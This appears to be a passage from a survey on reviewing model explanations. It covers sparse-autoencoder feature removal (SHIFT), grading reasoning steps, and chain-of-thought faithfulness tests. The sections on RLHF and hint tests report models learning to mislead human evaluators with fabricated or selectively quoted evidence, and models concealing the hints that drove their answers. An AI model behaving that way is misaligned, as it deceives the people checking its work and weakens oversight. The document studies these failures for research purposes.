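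To reduce the gap, the researchers retrained only the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class, stopping when the gap fell below 5 points. This lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images mattered. Ranking the images by features that the workers had called part of the object would have tested the workers' judgement more strictly.

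A feature that is spurious for one class can be legitimate for another. Flowers, for example, are a good reason to answer "daisy" but not "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features in the study, 63.8% were legitimate for some other class, so deleting them from the network would have made it worse at recognizing those other classes.

Sometimes a spurious feature lowers accuracy on its own class. The models were 54 points less accurate on photographs of car wheels that prominently showed the body of a car, presumably because they often answered with a type of car. For the five classes where accuracy dropped most, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from several classes. Many of the answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable answers to badly labelled photographs.

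### How sparse autoencoders separate features

Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to judge. Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts. Academia activates the neurons in the pattern (1, 0), nursing in (0, 1), and women in (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to academia and women, and the second to nursing and women.

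A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split this activity into many features, each active on few inputs. It writes the layer's activity h as

**h = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + ε**

Each vᵢ is the pattern for one feature, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If ĥ is the reproduction without ε, training minimises

**‖h − ĥ‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|**

The first term penalises a poor reproduction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, the activity (0.6, 0.8) could come from "women" at strength 1, or from "academia" at 0.6 together with "nursing" at 0.8. Both reproduce it exactly, but the second term is 1λ for "women" alone and 1.4λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

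Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. A person works that out afterwards from the texts that activate each one.

### SHIFT, step by step

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) present SHIFT, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to correct a classifier that has learned the wrong rule. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. A linear classifier had to tell professors from nurses using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

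1. **Find the features that matter.** The researchers estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each feature to zero. To avoid testing every feature separately, they used an approximation based on integrated gradients. This left 67 features with large effects.
2. **Judge each feature.** For each one, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession. One responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
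3. **Remove the irrelevant features** by setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
4. **Retrain, if necessary.** They trained the linear classifier again on the same biographies, with the 55 features still switched off.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, agreement with gender is the share of people for whom the classifier's answer matched the stereotype, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

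| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

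With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Most methods for removing spurious features need some examples like these, because they work by finding cases where the spurious feature and the label disagree. The training data here had none, so a rule based on gender fitted it as well as one based on profession. The researchers could choose between the rules because they knew what the features meant. Penalties on explanations also use this kind of knowledge, but SHIFT needed only 67 judgements and no marks on individual biographies.

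Retraining did not bring the gender rule back, because the classifier no longer had access to most of the information about gender.

### What the biographies test measured

The judges were the researchers, who had built the training data so that gender was the spurious feature. They write that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the spurious feature in advance. That is plausible, since the features come from the model, but this experiment didn't test it. A reviewer who expects a gender bias will recognise "née" as a sign of it much faster than one who doesn't know what might be wrong.

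Removing the features they chose worked better than removing the 55 that most helped the classifier predict gender on the balanced data. Accuracy on profession was the same, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher. They never judged the features of a sound classifier, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

Marks and colleagues also asked other people to rate how interpretable the features were, from 0 to 100. The most influential features in the biographies task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other reviewers might find the features harder to understand.

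The model's size also limits the result. Pythia-70M has about 70 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and the classifier relied heavily on obvious signs of gender such as names and pronouns. A larger model could represent the same bias in subtler ways.

### Replacing the human judge

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the features. For each feature, they gave the model five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature made more likely. The model then rated, from 0 to 4, the feature's connection to gender and to each profession.

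The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgements with their own on 60 features, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree 72% of the time. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions after looking at cases where the ratings differed. The model often missed real connections, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a connection. Current models are well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may be better judges.

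Their purpose was to compare autoencoders, not judges, and better autoencoders gave better results. On Pythia-70M, removing gender features with the 16 autoencoders of the original type raised accuracy at predicting profession from 59% to 88%. A single autoencoder of a newer type, which limits how many features can be active at once, raised it to 90%.

Their results on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, suggest that classifiers don't always learn the spurious rule. Classifiers trained on biased biographies relied mostly on profession. For professors and nurses, they were 86% accurate on profession and 64% accurate on gender. There was little gender bias to remove, so the researchers reversed the test by removing profession to make the classifiers better at predicting gender. Details of training, such as how many examples the classifier processed at once, affected which rule it learned.

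### Larger models and faster methods

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that relied on gender, using Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Their method, CircuitLasso, replaces the first step of SHIFT. It fits a regression that predicts the label from as few features as possible, then ranks the features by their weights. On Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting the features. The researchers still picked out the gender features by hand.

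The table includes a simpler method called a concept bottleneck. In the version that Marks and colleagues tested, someone lists 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The classifier's only inputs are measures of how closely a biography's internal representation resembles each word's. On Pythia-70M, the classifier was 83.3% accurate.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
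|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

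Removing features was much less effective here than on Pythia-70M unless the researchers also retrained the classifier. After removal, the classifiers' answers matched gender only 50% to 53% of the time, so the bias was mostly gone. But they were still poor at recognising professions, possibly because they had learned to rely mostly on gender and needed new weights without it. A developer who judged the correction before retraining could wrongly conclude that the reviewer had removed the wrong features.

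The concept bottleneck came close to the best results on Gemma-2-9B without anyone having to inspect features, which weakens the case for reviewing features one by one on this task. But the bottleneck works only if someone can list the legitimate evidence in advance. That is easy for distinguishing professors from nurses and much harder for detecting early signs of disease.

### Spurious features that the autoencoder misses

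Reviewers can reject only the features that the autoencoder has separated out. In the work by Marks and colleagues, the unexplained part ε, which a person cannot interpret, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity. An autoencoder trained on general text may also have no feature for a concept that is rare in that text but common in the data under review.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) simulated this problem by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each Pythia-70M autoencoder. With these reduced autoencoders, SHIFT reached 80.5% accuracy on the biographies, but worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%. After retraining, accuracy was 80.0%, and the classifier's answers still agreed with gender 68.8% of the time. The classifier could evidently still detect gender from activity that no remaining feature captured.

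To fix this, they trained the autoencoders further on text resembling the task. They searched a large text collection for passages similar to five biographies, and trained on about 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the results. With the reduced autoencoders, the extra training raised accuracy to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy to 78.8%. Retraining the classifier then raised them to 93.2% and 88.5%.

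With the full autoencoders, the extra training appeared to raise worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before the classifier was retrained. That comparison may not be fair, because Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose which features to remove, while their figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller benefit from removing features. They measured the share of the possible improvement that removal achieved:

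**(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)**

By this measure, SHIFT scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, before retraining. Working with the same language model, Gadgil and colleagues automatically removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender. Their best method scored 6.6% for professors and nurses and between 1% and 5% for three other pairs of professions. Their autoencoders covered only one layer and were trained on 100 million tokens, while those used by Marks and colleagues covered many layers and were trained on about 2 billion. The difference in scores shows how much the result of a review can depend on the tool that produces the features.

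The best method trained eight autoencoders in sequence, each on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce. Combining eight that differed only in their random starting points did worse than using one large autoencoder. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that these eight had learned many near-copies of the same gender features, so removing 20 features left other copies in place.

They also compared the features that large autoencoders learned in separate training runs. On average, a feature's closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.20 to 0.37, where 1 means identical. Two reviewers using autoencoders trained on the same data could therefore be judging quite different features.

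### Working out what a feature means

A reviewer of internal features has to work out what several examples have in common and then decide whether it is relevant to the task in every case, unlike someone reading a single attribution map. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

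The method finds the examples that activate each feature most, so the reviewer doesn't have to wait for an image with a hospital tag to come up. But a rare spurious feature may rank too low to be reviewed. Suppose a tag appears on 2% of the images in a class and adds 5 to the class score each time. Its average contribution is 0.1, so it would rank below a feature that adds 0.5 to every image's score.

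A written description could make the reviewer's job easier. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate a chosen class or internal feature. An AI model then captions the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. DEXTER needs only access to the classifier, not training data. When the researchers applied it to the five most active features for "dog sled" in one ImageNet classifier, none of them included a sled.

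DEXTER also generated reports on classifiers trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some classifiers learned from balanced sets of photographs, and others from sets with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. In a user study with 100 participants, crowd workers rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average.

Those ratings don't show that the reports help people detect bias, because the researchers had told participants about the biases in the data. Reports on the biased classifiers averaged about 4.2 and 4.1, and reports on the balanced ones about 3.9, so people liked both kinds. A better test would have given participants the reports without telling them about the biases, then asked which classifiers were biased.

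### Features that mix good and bad evidence

SHIFT gives the reviewer two choices for each feature, to keep it or remove it. Neither works well if the feature combines legitimate and spurious evidence. Imagine a feature that rises by 1 when a biography mentions nursing and by 1 when it describes a woman:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0 | 1 |
| Nurse | 1 | 2 |

If the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, this feature separates them perfectly. On balanced data, male nurses and female professors both score 1, so a classifier that uses only this feature must give them the same answer. It gets one of these two groups entirely wrong, so its overall accuracy is 75% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Removing the feature leaves the classifier guessing, which lowers its overall accuracy to 50%.

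If other features also respond to nursing, the reviewer can remove the mixed feature and let retraining shift its weight to the others. If none do, the developer needs an autoencoder that splits the mixed feature in two. Further training on biographies might produce one.

The reviewer may not realise that the feature is mixed. The texts that activate it most are all about female nurses, so they fit "nursing" and "women" equally well. Seeing the feature's value on a few biographies of male nurses and female professors would reveal the problem, but the reviewer would have to suspect gender already to ask for them.

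## Reading and grading a language model's stated reasoning

Attribution maps and internal features take special tools to produce and some practice to read, but many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, often improves performance on problems with several steps. It also seems ideal for review, because it puts the reasons in order and a reviewer who disagrees can point to the sentence that went wrong. If a model wrote that an X-ray shows disease because the image carries a certain hospital's tag, a reviewer could see the problem without a heatmap.

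Many researchers treat a model's stated reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chains of thought. In 217 of them, the central claims depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 of 35.

Reviewing a chain of thought raises two separate questions: whether people can judge the text, for example by finding a mistake in it, and whether the text is faithful. Even a sound argument may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

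### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

The way a program displays a model's reasoning affects how well people check it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 university students to check solutions to primary-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four displays and said whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted mistake, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit.

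The interactive displays had colour-coded quantities, a summary of the problem, and buttons for moving through the reasoning.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
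| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance.

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. A display could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Identifying the wrong step is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. The improvement from 66% to 85% on that test suggests that the diagram helped students follow the reasoning.

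These students could easily have solved the problems themselves, compared their answers with the model's, and looked for where the two differed. Reviewers can't do that with a problem beyond their ability, and the experiment doesn't show whether a diagram would help them.

### Grading steps instead of answers

Developers can also use reviewers' judgements of reasoning to train a model. With *outcome feedback*, they reward the model for a correct final answer however it reached that answer, so this method has the same weakness as correcting labels. With *process feedback*, they reward good reasoning steps, which requires someone or something to judge the steps.

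In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a language model gave a right answer with wrong reasoning. They trained the model on primary-school word problems in several ways. For each version, people checked the steps of 200 solutions that had correct answers. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

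Some versions also used a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is right. It helped choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. Versions without one used the most common answer among the 96.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
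| Imitating human solutions, reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the first, trained only on answers, more often gave right answers with wrong reasoning. If these rates held for all the problems, the first version would have given a right answer with flawed reasoning on about 15 in 100 problems, and the second on about 9 in 100. The best version in the study, which was trained further against a reward model, had wrong reasoning in 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% for the lowest rate reported in earlier research.

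The raters checking the steps often disagreed, even though the mathematics was simple. The 19.8% and 11.4% are averages over raters. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

A model can also use the right method but explain it in nonsensical sentences. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day.

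The reward model trained on final answers reduced wrong reasoning nearly as much as the one trained on steps. The answer-trained model's judgements matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. When a model relies on a spurious feature such as a hospital tag, a wrong reason usually leads to a right answer, so feedback on answers would probably be a much worse substitute for feedback on reasons.

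Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected step labels on a much larger scale. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. To make good use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer.

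The reward model learned to estimate the probability pᵢ that step i was correct. Its score for a whole solution was the product

**p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

A single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. A solution with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.99, scores about 0.90, but if one of those probabilities falls to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.27.

When this reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the correct final answer. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller models trained on identical solutions. Feedback on steps again produced better results than feedback on final answers. Human labels would have cost too much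 for this experiment, so the large reward model provided the labels instead.

These scores show that judging steps helps find correct answers. Because they measure only whether answers are correct, they don't show how often the chosen solutions reached correct answers through bad reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues had measured.

### What has replaced human step labels

Lightman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no simple way to automate feedback on steps. Developers have since found several. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists automatic labelling and formal verification among them, and proposes another, in which a program checks each step against rules declared in advance.

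**Repeated continuation.** A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step scores well if the continuations tend to reach the right answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 method by Wang and others used eight continuations per step, written by a different model from the one that wrote the solution. A bad reason that reliably leads to the right answer would therefore score well.

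**A language model as the judge.** *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and then answers questions. The researchers checked 50 of the system's attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. When a second language model checked the labels, agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, the last being little better than chance. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and the models had to judge whether a step added useful new information, which is partly a matter of opinion. The low agreement is still a concern, because reasoning steps are what a reviewer of reasons would care about most.

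*LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a mathematical proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and labels the step correct if Lean accepts it. A faulty translation can produce a wrong label. In one example, a proof used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version referred to that fact in a form the software did not recognise, so *LeanPRM* labelled the sound step incorrect.

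Someone must also decide what counts as a mistake. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. A standard test for such systems counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. Two graders could therefore read the same step correctly and still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

None of these methods extends easily to detecting spurious features outside mathematics. A proof checker can verify whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a hospital tag is a legitimate premise for a diagnosis.

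### Training a model on approval

Reviewers' approval can stop being a good measure of quality once it becomes the goal of training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which a reward model learns to imitate people's judgements and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

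In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten computing or engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained one question-answering model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from a public website. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a trial, people had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

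Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgements:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
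| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Their feedback showed that the trained models, which nobody had instructed to mislead anyone, invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers and made arguments that were consistent but false. The models' programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

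The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators might have caught more errors without such tight time limits. The outputs were arguments and programs rather than chains of thought. But an argument for an answer is an explanation, and the experiment shows that training can make explanations more persuasive without making the answers better. Similarly, penalising a classifier's attribution maps can remove a spurious feature from the maps while the classifier still relies on it. A developer who trains a model on reviewers' grades therefore needs other evidence to check the result, such as grades from experts who have no time limit.

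Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance on these outputs.

### The hint test

All of this concerns whether reasoning looks right to the person or program judging it. To find out whether the text shows what drove the answer, researchers plant an influence and look for it in the text:

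1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Record how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The hint works like a spurious feature that the researchers control. Since nothing else in the question has changed, they can be fairly confident that the hint caused the switch, so a complete explanation of the answer would mention the hint.

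Barez and colleagues describe the results that made the test well known. In 2023, Turpin and others arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position in the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for whichever answer the model had chosen. In 2025, Chen and others tested newer models that write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in the prompt about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

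Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models available in December 2025 hints that pointed to wrong answers. Each hint was either a tag that appeared to mark the answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually right believed it. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). Among models with a reasonable number of trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

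The other 79% of trials do not necessarily show hidden influence, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. Suppose a model follows the hint in 20 of 100 trials, mentions it in 15 of those, and ignores it without comment in the other 80. Mehta's method would give a mention rate of 15%, while the usual hint test, which counts only the trials in which the model followed the hint, would give 75%. Mehta also detected mentions by searching for keywords, including common phrases such as "note that", so the search could have counted mentions where there were none.

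Mehta's attempts to make the models more open are more informative. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but had three costs:

- On questions with no hint, the models reported one 68.2% of the time.
- Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.
- They followed the hints more often, by 23.7 points.

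After each ordinary trial, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies said yes. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them. This is weak evidence because the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have looked again and found the hint after being asked. Models that often report hints that aren't there may also be inclined to say yes.

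The result of a hint test also depends on which text the reviewer reads. Many models write a long passage of thinking and then a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking, and in 11.8% it did not acknowledge it anywhere. A reviewer would therefore have found an acknowledgement in about a third of the cases by reading only the visible answers, and in about 88% by reading the thinking.

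This is far more than Chen and others found in 2025. The studies used different models and hints, so the difference doesn't prove that chains of thought have become more complete, but it does show that a low rate in one study shouldn't be assumed to apply to all models.

Models released in 2026 still follow hints. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took questions that four models had answered correctly and added a sentence saying that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models switched to that option 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the sentence said that most people had chosen it. GPT-5.4 followed the expert least often, at 17.0%, and Gemma-4-31B most often, at 66.0%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and examined only the answers, so their results don't show whether a chain of thought would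 have mentioned the expert.

They also point out that following an expert is sometimes reasonable. When the expert's choice was correct, the models' accuracy was 84.9%, compared with about 49% without a hint. A reviewer might accept an expert's opinion as good evidence, but can judge this only if the model's stated reasoning mentions the expert.

### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

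Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** The steps matter to the answer. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, that step fails this condition.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer really comes from the reasoning, which is not just a justification for an answer reached in another way.
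- **Completeness.** The text includes every important cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the standards of the subject, such as logic or law. They do not strictly require this, because a model can faithfully report a bad argument.

Besides hint tests, they cite solutions in which a model wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change. The correct value must have come from outside the written calculation. In another example, researchers examined the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying.

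Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced a large network, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest false. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and by its standard at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed.

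One of these tests replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in as many as 60% in one. Another test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, then checked whether it still gave the same answer. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations in every setting contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

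Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated up to 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If n responses switched and c of them mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

**1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and the hint about a professor, this chance approached 90% with 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it hardly rose for hints hidden in formatting or tags.

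This measure overstates how often someone who reads only one response would learn of the hint. Suppose 1 response in 10 mentions the hint. The chance of at least one mention is 10% with one response and about 41% with five, even though the individual responses are no more complete. A rise with k shows only that the model sometimes mentions the hint. Even occasional mentions could be useful, because a reviewer who generates many responses to the same question is more likely to find a hidden influence than one who studies a single response closely.

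For their last argument, they estimated how much of the hint's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning text, and found that some of it does even when the text never mentions the hint. For instance, a hint that the answer is A might lead the model to write three arguments for A, and those arguments might then cause it to answer A, rather than just justify an answer it had already reached.

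This is a good reply to the claim that chains of thought have nothing to do with answers, but it is less useful to a reviewer looking for spurious features. Three arguments for A would hide the professor's influence equally well whether they were honest or dishonest. If a model diagnosed disease from a hospital tag but wrote only about the bones, the reviewer would approve the text whether we called it incomplete or unfaithful.

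The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend using several kinds of test. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They also want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as people also check them in other ways. Both positions are consistent with the rule that reviewers, including auditors searching for a hidden objective, should investigate a model when its chain of thought contains a bad reason, but should not approve it merely because they find none.

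Stated reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models solving hard mathematics problems sometimes took plainly illogical steps without acknowledging them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56 (a false-alarm rate of 71%). The paper takes the 13 correct flags as a sign that the strongest models know they are being illogical, but with so many false alarms they are weak evidence that the model knew which steps were bad.

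### Measuring which steps mattered

A reviewer who reads a long chain of thought has to decide which sentences to take seriously. Du and colleagues measured this directly. They stopped a model's reasoning just before a given step and had the model finish it many times from there, then did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

**P( original final answer | text up to and including the step ) − P( original final answer | text before the step )**

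If 26 of 50 continuations that start before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of 50 that start after it do, the step's importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

These numbers match their main example, a solution to a competition geometry problem. In one step, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again. In a later step, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps read like ordinary self-checking, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

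Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the probability. When the true probability is near one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance would often make a step look important. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting changes across the whole sequence of steps. They called a step important if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. In the smallest model they tested, with its long thinking mode turned off, only about 2% of steps qualified.

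A step can be true and useful and still get a low score. If a model would almost always get part of a calculation right, writing that part out adds almost nothing to the probability, even though the answer logically depends on it.

The method also adds to what the hint test shows. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of a model's responses contained at least one important step, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint. The hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint made little difference. Such reasoning resembles a placebo explanation, because it reads like a reason but doesn't affect the outcome.

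Du and colleagues then tested whether language models acting as judges could pick out the important steps just by reading. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed, or about a sixth on a new set of problems. They also trained judges on solutions whose steps had been measured for importance. The table shows how many of the steps these trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, on problems similar to those in their training.

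| Solutions | Trained judges | Highest possible score, given the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 55% to 60% | 61% to 62% |
| Right final answer | 8% to 16% | 72% |

The result for wrong answers may look better than it is, because the important step in those solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to find. The result for right answers matters more here, because a model that predicts for the wrong reasons is hardest to catch when its answers are right.

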